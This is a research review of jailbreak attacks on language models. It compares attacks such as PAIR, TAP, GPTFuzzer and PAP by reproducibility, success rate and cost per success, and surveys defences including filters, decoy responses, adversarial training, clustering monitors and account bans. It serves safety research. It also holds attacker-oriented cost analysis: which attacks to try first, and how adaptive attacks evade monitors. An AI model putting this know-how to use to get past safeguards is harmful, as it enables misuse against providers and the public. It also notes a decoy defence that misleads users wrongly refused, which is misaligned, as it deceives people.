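Some differences come from the code rather than the measurement. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into working attacks. One language model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line. The second model then corrects any mismatches, for a limited number of rounds. The process takes 28 minutes on average.

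Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them without the original code. They tested each attack on the requests and target used in its original paper, with the same settings and judge where possible. The new success rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, because differences in both directions largely cancelled out. The typical difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it.

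An uneven repair procedure also raised the average. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, a more capable coding agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, but attacks that did unexpectedly well got no such review. Without the extra repairs, the average would have been one or two points below zero instead of just above it.

Details missing from a paper can make a large difference to the success rate. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built with and without the original code. The success rate averaged 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Two teams following the same paper could therefore get results about 20 points apart because it leaves out retry rules, default settings or formatting.

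The collection includes PAIR, which scored 64% compared with a published 62%, and TAP, which scored 86% compared with a published 94%. It does not include GPTFuzzer, MPA, AutoDAN or Rainbow Teaming, so it cannot be used to check the published results for MCTS or evolutionary search.

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten targets, using the same requests and judge throughout. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9.1% on GPT-OSS 120B. On GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and TAP was among those at 0%. The choice of attack and target alone can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published results. However, each attack kept its original budget, so the test does not show how the methods would rank with equal budgets.

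### What a comparable result would state

Two success rates are comparable only if both papers give enough detail about the following:

- The target: its exact version, system prompt, sampling settings and any filters around it. Rates can change sharply between versions, as PAP's did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.
- The budget: the maximum number of queries per request, preferably with the success rate at smaller budgets too.
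- The seeds: where the starting prompts came from, and whether anyone chose them using the test requests. The number of queries GPTFuzzer needed depended heavily on its seeds.
- The judge: whether it also guided the search, and how often it agrees with people. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each target and attack, where these could differ.
- The denominator: attempts, requests, or requests that at least one of several templates got answered. The rate for the same requests without an attack belongs beside it.
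- Repeated runs: how many there were and how much they varied. A large set of requests reduces sampling error, but it can't show whether a second search would find equally good prompts.

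## What search costs compared with templates

Anyone can try a published template for the price of one query. A search also has to pay for all the prompts that fail, and for the models that write and score them. The fairest single measure for comparing the two is the cost per success:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average spending per request}}{\text{success rate}}$$

The average cost per success has to include the requests that failed. If an attack spends $0.50 per request and succeeds on 5% of them, 100 requests cost $50 and yield five successes, so each success costs $10. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to measure how much extra effort a defence forces on an attacker.

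### What there is to count

Queries to the target are the easiest cost to count, but they can be a small part of the total. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) gives the average number of other model calls that several attacks made per seed:

| Method | Writing, checking and ranking prompts | Judging answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 3.08 | 4.00 | 7.08 |
| PAIR | 7.19 | 7.56 | 14.75 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 17.58 | 8.11 | 25.69 |
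| TAP | 38.84 | 5.92 | 44.76 |

If the judge scored each answer once, TAP made about six queries to the target and PAIR made between seven and eight. However, TAP made three times as many other calls as PAIR.

GPTFuzzer has the opposite profile, since a search of 50,000 queries needs only 500 calls to the model that rewrites templates.

Computing time depends heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues timed five judges on 1,540 answers. Their own small classifier took 37 seconds, ChatGPT took 9 minutes and GPT-4 took 1 hour 27 minutes. At those speeds, judging the answers from a 50,000-query search one at a time would take 20 minutes with the classifier and 47 hours with GPT-4.

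The classifier ran quickly, but making it was slow because Yu and colleagues first labelled 7,700 answers by hand. At 30 seconds per answer, that would take about 64 hours. Templates also take human work to write, but people who copy them don't have to repeat it.

Finally, the provider may block the account. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use more computation on each prompt and send fewer prompts, but it doesn't quantify the risk. If blocks depend only on the number of queries, an attack that needs 300 queries per success uses up three accounts for each success on a service that blocks accounts after 100. In practice a provider may also recognise a familiar template at once, in which case a short attack is no safer than a long one.

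### A worked case from 2023

In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, screening 77 human-written templates on 100 questions took 7,700 queries, and the best template worked on 20% of the questions. A search of 50,000 queries produced a template that worked on 60%.

Suppose that both rates hold on new questions, and that the attacker sends each new question once, inside the chosen template. After N new questions, the costs per success, in queries, are

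$$\text{template: } \frac{7{,}700 + N}{0.2N} \qquad\qquad \text{search: } \frac{50{,}000 + N}{0.6N}$$

Setting them equal and multiplying both sides by 0.6N gives

$$3(7{,}700 + N) = 50{,}000 + N, \quad\text{so}\quad 2N = 26{,}900 \quad\text{and}\quad N = 13{,}450.$$

| New questions | Queries per success, screened template | Queries per success, searched template |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 390 | 835 |
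| 1,000 | 43.5 | 85 |
| 13,450 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

For an attacker with a few hundred questions, the search costs about twice as much per success as templates but gets three times as many answers. The extra answers may matter more to someone who needs most of the questions answered.

The same algebra works for other figures. If F is the number of queries spent in advance and p is the success rate, with subscripts T for the template and S for the search, the break-even point is

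$$N^* = \frac{p_T F_S - p_S F_T}{p_S - p_T}.$$

The result is sensitive to the success rates, and the 60% is probably too high for new questions. If the true rate were 50% and the screened template stayed at 20%, the break-even point would rise to 20,500 questions. The best human-written template already worked on 99% of questions against the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, so even a search that reached 100% would need 4.18 million questions to break even.

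The comparison also depends on whether someone else has already done the work. An attacker who reads online which template is best skips the 7,700 queries, and the break-even point moves to 25,000 questions. If someone also publishes the searched template, neither attacker needs any queries in advance, and the searched template uses fewer queries from the first question, 1.7 per success against 5.

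The search has the advantage when an attacker uses several templates. The best five human-written templates together got answers to 47% of the questions, while the best five from the search got answers to 87%. If the attacker sends all five for every question, the break-even point is about 8,400 questions.

Both approaches can be made to use fewer queries upfront. By the formula, any search that reached 60% in fewer than 23,100 queries would have used fewer queries than screening from the start. TurboFuzzLLM later worked with a budget of 4,000 queries, though on a different model and different questions.

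Screening now takes fewer queries too. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, point out that testing about 100 known jailbreaks on 1,000 requests takes some 100,000 queries. They use a bandit method that tries a few jailbreaks on each request and gradually shifts towards those that work, so the number of queries grows with the number of requests but not with the number of jailbreaks. Full screening of their 70 jailbreaks on 9,036 training requests would take 632,520 queries, while trying one jailbreak per request would take 9,036. They ran their main tests only on models with public weights because commercial models would have cost too much at that scale.

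### If the developer patches the template first

All of this assumes that the template keeps working. Developers cannot patch copies of Llama-2 that people have already downloaded, but they can change a hosted model at any time.

An attacker who asks 100 questions a day needs about four and a half months to ask 13,450. Shen and colleagues found that the best template for GPT-3.5 was half as effective on the November 2023 version as on the June version, released about five months earlier. On that schedule, the attacker would barely have broken even on the search before the template began to fail.

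If both templates stop working after 5,000 questions, the screened one has used 12.7 queries per success and the searched one 18.3. The searched template never becomes as efficient as the screened one, and the attacker has to run a new search.

A public template may well fail sooner, though, since developers can read it too. If the screened template stops working after 1,000 questions and the searched one after 5,000, the cost is 43.5 for the screened template and 18.3 for the searched one. Patching therefore does more damage to whichever approach has the larger share of its costs still to recover, and early patches aimed at public templates make search relatively cheaper. Chu and colleagues saw hand-written templates fail first after the February 2024 update to GPT-3.5.

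### A worked case from 2026

In tree search on the Claude models of 2026, TAP writes new prompts for every request and leaves no reusable template. It therefore has no upfront cost and no break-even point, only a cost per success.

The settings in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* allow TAP at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per request, if each search starts from a single root. On Opus 4.8, TAP ran on 7,826 requests and had 667 confirmed successes, so the cost is at most

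$$\frac{7{,}826 \times 24}{667} = 282 \text{ queries per success.}$$

The table repeats this for the other attacks and models. The figures for PAP, the single persuasive rewrite, are based on an assumed one query per request, and those for h4rm3l on an assumed one query per static attack.

| Attack | Maximum queries per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 1 | 33 | 237 | 13 |
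| TAP | 24 | 282 | 478 | 274 |
| h4rm3l (static) | 6 | 587 | 2,762 | not run |
| PAIR | 96 | 1,253 | 2,043 | not run |

Static attacks need at least twice as many queries per success as TAP on Opus 4.8, and almost six times as many on Fable 5. In 2023, reusable templates needed fewer queries than search for anyone with a modest number of questions. Here they need more because they almost never work. These figures cover six old public techniques, not templates in general.

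The figures for TAP and PAIR are upper limits, since both stop early when the scorer reports a success. Early stopping makes little difference to TAP's figure, because most of its searches fail and run to the end. On Opus 4.8, the scorer reported a success on about 1,226 requests. Even if each of those searches had stopped after one query, TAP would still have used about 239 queries per success, unless it had also deleted many prompts as off topic.

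PAIR's limit is looser because its scorer stopped nearly half of the searches on Opus 4.8 early. Franco still abandoned a PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 after starting it, because of the expense.

The number of queries TAP needs per success also varies widely across its three rounds. On Fable 5.1, the first round used at most three queries per request and produced 364 successes, or one for every 65 queries. The next two rounds used up to 21 more queries on each remaining request and added just over 300 successes, at up to about 500 queries each. An attacker who wants as many harmful answers as possible from a fixed number of queries would therefore do better to move to another request after one round, and has reason to continue only if they need a particular answer.

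The comparison with PAP gives a similar result. On Opus 4.8, TAP produced 432 more successes than PAP but used up to 179,998 more queries, or 417 for each additional success. That figure was 500 on Fable 5 and 2,045 on Fable 5.1, where PAP did almost as well as TAP.

These counts leave out the attacker and judge calls, which narrow TAP's advantage over h4rm3l. Suppose TAP uses one call to write each prompt, one to check that it is still on topic and one to score the answer. Each query then requires three other calls, and TAP's total on Opus 4.8 rises to about 1,126 calls per success. h4rm3l's total is about 1,174, because a static attack needs a judge but no writer. TAP's advantage therefore nearly disappears on Opus 4.8, but on Fable 5 it still needs only roughly 1,900 calls to h4rm3l's 5,500. PAP, with one call to write and one to judge, needs about 100 on Opus 4.8 and 710 on Fable 5.

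Calls differ in price, however. Franco ran the attacker model on local hardware, so those calls used computing time but incurred no API fees. A model of about 30 billion parameters is also usually much cheaper to run than the model it attacks.

### What a reusable jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a static attack that works broadly. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques from a collection of 67 on four models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse.

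| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The first two prices are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies totals of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker can then reuse such a jailbreak cheaply. Over 100 requests with a 75% success rate, the $58 adds 77 cents to each success.

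An average can be misleading if many of the jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances to find one. FAR.AI therefore also estimated how much an attacker should expect to spend before finding the first jailbreak. It multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of combinations tried and the number of attempts per combination, then raised the result if the successful combinations shared most of their techniques.

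Most of the attempts go into confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. FAR.AI's calculation requires 103 attempts to show with reasonable confidence that a combination meets the 75% standard. Testing every combination that thoroughly would be wasteful, so the assumed attacker first tries each one eight times and drops it if it fails more than half the time. If 5% of combinations survive, the average falls to

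$$8 + 0.05 \times (103 - 8) = 12.75 \text{ attempts per combination.}$$

With this screening, the estimates for the areas where FAR.AI found any jailbreaks range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without it, they range from $719 to $954 for Grok and from $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. TurboFuzzLLM saved most of its queries in the same way, by abandoning poor templates early.

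FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber area, while the technical report gives $206. The figures differ because they are different kinds of estimate, and the lower one is presumably the simple average. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but the report's definition requires it to work in only one.

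The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost, not a measured price. FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations and found no universal jailbreaks. If one in 330 combinations worked, a test of that size would find three on average, but would still find none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI could therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 330 works, and it converted that rate into dollars. The bound is the same, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the one area where random combinations also failed on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one model, and a larger test that found nothing would have raised it.

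Expert selection lowers the price considerably. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 further combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These were about 12 times as likely as random combinations to work on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The prices exclude the expert's time and the work of collecting the techniques and building the software that combines them. FAR.AI warns that for attackers without its tools, the prices are useful only for comparing models. Some combinations include a fixed follow-up message, so not all are single-turn.

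FAR.AI excluded methods that search against the target because it considered them too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests, so its prices cover only static attacks. It expects search methods to do better against the most resistant models, where static attacks stop making progress.

They also produce something reusable. TAP needs a new search for each request, and at an assumed five cents per query, its 478 queries per success on Fable 5 would cost about $24.

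### Counting tokens

Queries vary in length, so tokens are a better guide to price. Liu and colleagues compared ASTRA, which stores lessons from its earlier attempts and gives them to the attacker model, with PAIR on 400 HarmBench requests. Both could make up to ten queries per request. The figures are averages over eight models:

| | ASTRA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.6% | 30.7% |
| Queries, successful requests only | 2.4 | 5.5 |
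| Tokens per query, all models included | 10,710 | 1,936 |
| Tokens per success, as published | 31,890 | 34,684 |
| Tokens per success, failures charged in full | about 51,500 | about 54,400 |

The published totals are too low because they apply the average number of queries on successful requests to all requests, although a failed search normally uses its full query budget. The last row counts ten queries for each failure. This raises PAIR's average from 5.5 to 8.6 queries per request. At 1,936 tokens per query and a success rate of 30.7%, PAIR uses about 54,400 tokens per success.

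ASTRA still uses fewer resources than PAIR overall, but only by about 5%. The difference in queries to the target is much larger, at about 5 per success for ASTRA and 28 for PAIR, because ASTRA moves most of its work to the attacker's side, where the target's provider can't see it. The figures also combine averages from eight very different models, so PAIR could easily use fewer resources than ASTRA on any one of them.

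Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks and compared each one's success rate with its average number of tokens per query. PAIR was again among the attacks that used a lot of tokens, and several others used far fewer.

Token totals depend on what researchers count. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) counts the visible input and output of the attacker, target and judge, including retries, with a single tokeniser. This makes methods comparable, but it omits the hidden reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer. Providers generally charge for that reasoning, so the actual bill can be much larger, especially if the target produces a lot of it before refusing. He and Li therefore also checked their totals for one model against the usage its provider reported.

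A weak attack can look efficient because it stops early, so *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) compares methods at the same success rate. It runs each method with six budgets, from 2 million to 8 million tokens, and reports the lowest average token use that reaches a 75% success rate. If a method reached 60% after using 2 million tokens, 76% after 3 million and 90% after 8 million, its result would be 3 million. A method that never reaches 75% gets no figure. The paper also splits the totals among the models that plan, write, answer and judge, so readers with cheaper access to one of them can recalculate the price.

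*Learning to Coordinate* counts only the tokens used during the attack. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an agent evolves attack strategies, reports the dollar cost of the search beforehand. Two runs cost $115.85 in API fees and took about 15 hours. Judging made up 54% to 72% of the spending, because three models scored every answer, while writing the prompts cost almost nothing. Testing the finished strategies on another model cost $1 to $3. Testing ten models would therefore cost about $13 to $15 each, most of it for the original search.

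### When each approach is cheaper

When a good template already exists, using it is cheaper than searching. It needs no attacker model, and the attacker can read the answers instead of using a judge. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, report a 97% success rate on GPT-4o with a template, though a small attacker model fills it in for each request. If each attempt costs two cents, a success costs 2.1 cents, and no search could save enough to be worth running. At two cents per attempt, the static attacks that Franco tried on Opus 4.8 would cost almost $12 per success.

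In a more recent example, He and Li's static attack succeeded on an average of 80.7% of requests against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sends two messages, so it falls just outside the single-turn definition. The attacker pays for about 9,000 tokens of fixed text on every request, which He and Li consider far cheaper than the searches they compared it with.

A coding agent also built new versions of the attack, for about $3 and 200,000 tokens each. Spread over 100 requests with an 80% success rate, the $3 adds less than four cents to each success. This weakens the assumption that templates are slow to replace because people have to write them. If an agent can produce a working variant for a few dollars, replacing a patched template costs the attacker much less than a new GPTFuzzer search of 50,000 queries.

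Search uses queries more efficiently when the available templates fail. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, all 77 human-written templates failed on 46 questions, using 3,542 queries without a success. Searching separately for each question got the model to answer 43 of them, at about 190 queries per success.

Between these extremes, it makes sense to try the cheapest attack first and use more expensive ones only on the requests where it fails. On the Claude models, that means trying a single rewrite (PAP) before any tree search (TAP), since PAP's cost per success was between a half and a twentieth of TAP's. Searching for a reusable template makes sense only for an attacker with thousands of requests and a target that changes slowly, or for a developer who will train on the results and doesn't need them to keep working.

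## How defences change what search can achieve

A search needs answers it can learn from, prompts that get past any filters, and enough queries to make progress. Defenders can interfere with all three, and they can also train a model on the prompts that searches find.

### Answers that give a search little to learn from

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (June 2026), Subhadip Mitra ran the same evolutionary search on several models, allowing 30 generations of 30 prompts. The search reached a fitness of 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but never exceeded 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

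Mitra's explanation is that Claude refused softly, acknowledging the scenario in a prompt and then steering away from it. The judge scored these responses as ambiguous. Every kind of attack received the same score of 0.4, so the search could not use the scores to rank candidates.

The same would be true of a model that bluntly refused everything, since every candidate would score 0. On GPT-4o-mini, two kinds of attack scored 0, two scored 0.4 and two scored 0.8, and the search could build on those differences. The uniformity of the answers seems to matter, not their softness.

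The uniformity may also come partly from the judge, which checked for refusal phrases, assigned only a few distinct scores, and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 answers. Two ambiguous answers would both score 0.4 even if one came much closer to complying. Every prompt also contained the same placeholder request, which named no specific harm, so some of Claude's answers may have been vague because the request was.

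The budget of 900 prompts was small, and Mitra accepts that a longer search might have done better. However, the search had stopped reaching new kinds of attack by about generation 20, so running it for longer might not have helped. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports a differently designed search that raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0% to 100%, with an average of 12.5 queries and no access to output probabilities. That search had the advantage of starting with templates that other researchers had tailored to each model. Even so, its success shows that Claude's answers contained enough information to guide some searches.

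GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The method that needed 12.5 queries in that comparison succeeded only 40% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and needed 79.3 queries on average. The Fable models of 2026 often return no text, which gives a search even less feedback than a soft refusal. But TAP found more than half of its successes on those models in its first round, before it had any answers to learn from, so withholding feedback can't prevent those successes.

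### Hiding probabilities and faking success

A provider can also withhold token probabilities, which AutoDAN needs and without which MPA does much worse on some models.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how much such information is worth. If each response reveals at most I bits about what the attacker wants to learn, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, the number of queries must be at least

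$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

To limit the chance of failure to 5%, the attacker needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. That takes at least 864 queries at 0.005 bits per response, or at least 86 at 0.05 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin found a similar pattern in experiments on seven models, covering jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 when they also saw the model's raw token scores, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

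The formula describes an attacker who is learning a hidden fact. A jailbreak can also succeed by luck on the first draft, so the bound is not a guaranteed minimum for every search. Using probabilities does not always help, either. On GPT-4.1 mini, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* found that a search using them succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 98% for the search that did not use them.

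A defender can also give the attacker false information. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe ProAct, which acts when the target refuses. One language model writes a harmless text that looks like a harmful answer, and another checks that it is convincing. If the attacker's judge accepts the decoy, the search stops with a false success.

Across six models and four sets of requests, ProAct cut PAIR's highest success rate from 90% to no more than 4%, and TAP's from 94% to 21%. The test favoured the defence because GPT-4.1 mini both judged answers for the attackers and checked the decoys. An attacker with a better judge might be harder to fool.

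ProAct did not lower scores on a test of instruction following, as expected, because it acts only after a refusal and ordinary instructions rarely cause one. The test does not cover harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Users who make such requests would get a misleading text instead of an honest refusal.

### Filters and family resemblance

In *JailbreakRadar*, the conference version of their 2024 comparison, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models. They used 160 questions in 16 categories and allowed most searches up to 50 changes to a prompt. They then added eight defences, separately and together. Seven filtered prompts or answers, and the eighth was a reminder to the model to behave responsibly.

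The table gives the share of questions on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the models it could run on. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that checks prompts for signs of a jailbreak.

| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-written template | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Random search from a known template | 87% | 0% | 0% |
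| GCG | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 19% |

The attacks in the first four rows start from text that people wrote in advance. Chu and colleagues found that their prompts resemble one another and differ from ordinary messages, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. Random search was the most successful attack against undefended models but among the easiest to block. PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each question, and these are more varied and closer to normal prose.

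Using proven templates as seeds saves GPTFuzzer many queries on an undefended model, but a filter can recognise those templates. Ranking attacks by their success rates on undefended models can therefore give the wrong order for a product that has filters.

Some of the remaining successes for PAIR (16%) and TAP (19%) are probably on questions that neither the models nor the filters treat as harmful. With no attack and no added defence, the models already answered 42% of the questions, including most of those on political campaigning and unlicensed professional advice.

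The main results also leave out how often the eight defences together block harmless prompts. If each of the seven filters wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 7%.

### Training against a search

Filters leave the model unchanged. Training can make it more resistant, but training on a fixed set of prompts may protect it mainly against similar ones, as Rainbow Teaming's tests on Llama 2 showed.

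Li and Song therefore train the attacker and the defender together. They first published their system in November 2025 as ACE-Safety and renamed it MACE in a revision a year later. It runs for four rounds. In each one, the attacker uses MCTS to find rewrites that work on the current defender, and then both models learn from the results. The training material comes from three sources:

- prompts from the current attacker, tried on the current defender
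- prompts from the current attacker, tried on the previous defender, which supplies more successes once the current one has improved
- older prompts that still work after the defender's latest update.

The search also records how hard each attack was to find. If a fraction s of the attempts on a request succeeded, and the path to a prompt took L rewrites, its difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{s}{L}.$$

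A prompt found after one rewrite, on a request where 60% of attempts worked, has a difficulty of 0.40, while one found after three rewrites, where 4% worked, has a difficulty of 0.99. The defender gets more credit for a good answer to a difficult attack and a larger penalty for a bad answer to an easy one. Li and Song call this difficulty score a rough guide, since a prompt that took many rewrites scores as difficult even when every attempt succeeds.

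The defender's reward averages two scores out of 10, one for harmlessness and one for how responsible and constructive the answer is, because a defender that learned only to avoid harm could refuse everything. A blunt refusal that scores 9 and 4 gets a reward of 6.5, while a helpful, safe answer that scores 9 on both gets 9.

Li and Song tested the defender on four small open models against GCG, PAIR and TAP. It reduced the average attack success rate, measured as in their test of MPA, from 65.1% to 8.8%. With SafeDecoding, the next-best defence, the rate was 11.9%. When they stopped updating the attacker during training, the attack success rate against the defender was 12.8 points higher.

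The rate was 17.5% against MACE's own final attacker, about twice the average for the older attacks. This figure is more useful to anyone facing an attacker who also improves.

The cost in ordinary usefulness was small:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before | After | Helpfulness out of 10, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 46.6% | 48.1% | 4.36 | 4.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.8% | 63.9% | 7.00 | 6.82 |
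| Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 16.9% | 6.62 | 6.50 |

The refusal rates are high to begin with because the tests use harmless requests that look suspicious. SafeDecoding did worse on both measures for all three models. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on eight H800 graphics processors, and a developer only has to do this once. Li and Song did not test the method on a leading commercial model.

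### Layers that fail differently

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends several layers of defence, so that one can stop what another misses. It gives developers five pieces of advice:

- Monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even when the final answer is disguised.
- Train detectors on the model's internal activity, which can be harder to fool than a filter that reads only text.
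- Use separate filters for prompts and answers, and let them see the whole conversation.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.
- Test combinations of known attacks, since these often work better than single ones.

The results of *JailbreakRadar* show why the layers should be of different kinds. Erase, a defence that checks shortened versions of a prompt, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 each cut PAIR's success rate from 64% to 33%. If all eight defences had failed independently, multiplying their separate effects would give a combined success rate of about 5%, but the measured rate was 16%. For TAP, the same calculation gives 9%, against a measured 19%. The defences evidently tended to miss the same prompts. Three were successive versions of Llama Guard, and all eight worked with text. FAR.AI's first two recommendations would add different sources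 of evidence.

FAR.AI attributes the resistance of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. However, it tested only static attacks. Layers that stop fixed prompts may not stop an attack that adapts to them, given Nasr and colleagues' success against published defences.

### Limits on queries and accounts

A query limit affects some searches much more than others. If an account can send 1,000 queries a day, a GPTFuzzer search of 50,000 queries takes 50 days, while a TAP search of 24 can finish in minutes. A limit low enough to stop TAP would also stop many ordinary users.

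A provider can instead look for the pattern that a search leaves. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that groups prompts with similar meanings. When a group grows large enough, a language model reads a sample of it and decides whether the prompts together look like an attack. If they do, the defence blocks every later prompt that falls into the group.

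This defence cut PAIR's success rate from 80% to 9%, and that of an evolutionary search from 77% to 0%. The test did not include a target's answers, so success means only that the defence let a harmful prompt through. Both searches refine earlier prompts in small steps, so their candidates end up in the same few groups. Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to the defence regained success rates of up to 100%.

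Grouping can also work across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks split across many accounts. After two months of attempts to defeat it, the researchers found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of a prompt across accounts. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage over a standard monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew, which matters for a provider with millions of users.

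Account bans add a cost for each detected attempt. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to measure it. Testers who attack the model keep their accounts, but learn when they would have lost them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. The attacker's total time is then

$$\text{total} = \text{time spent searching} + \text{bans} \times \text{time per new account}.$$

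Suppose a search takes ten hours and leads to four bans. If each replacement account takes two hours to get, the total is 18 hours. If identity checks raise the time per account to 20 hours, the total is 90 hours. Bans therefore do little to slow a search without identity checks, and they add the most time to searches that send many suspicious prompts.

The hypothetical developer in this safety case also pays people to report jailbreaks and retrains its models on known ones every 24 hours. At that speed, a template that took a long search to find would rarely work for long enough to justify the search, provided that the developer noticed it. Clymer and colleagues describe how to assess such a system but give no measurements from a real one.

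These measures work only while the model runs on the provider's servers. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't ban them, count their queries or hide the probabilities. Safety training stays with the model, but others can undo it, as someone had done with the Qwen attacker model in Franco's tests.
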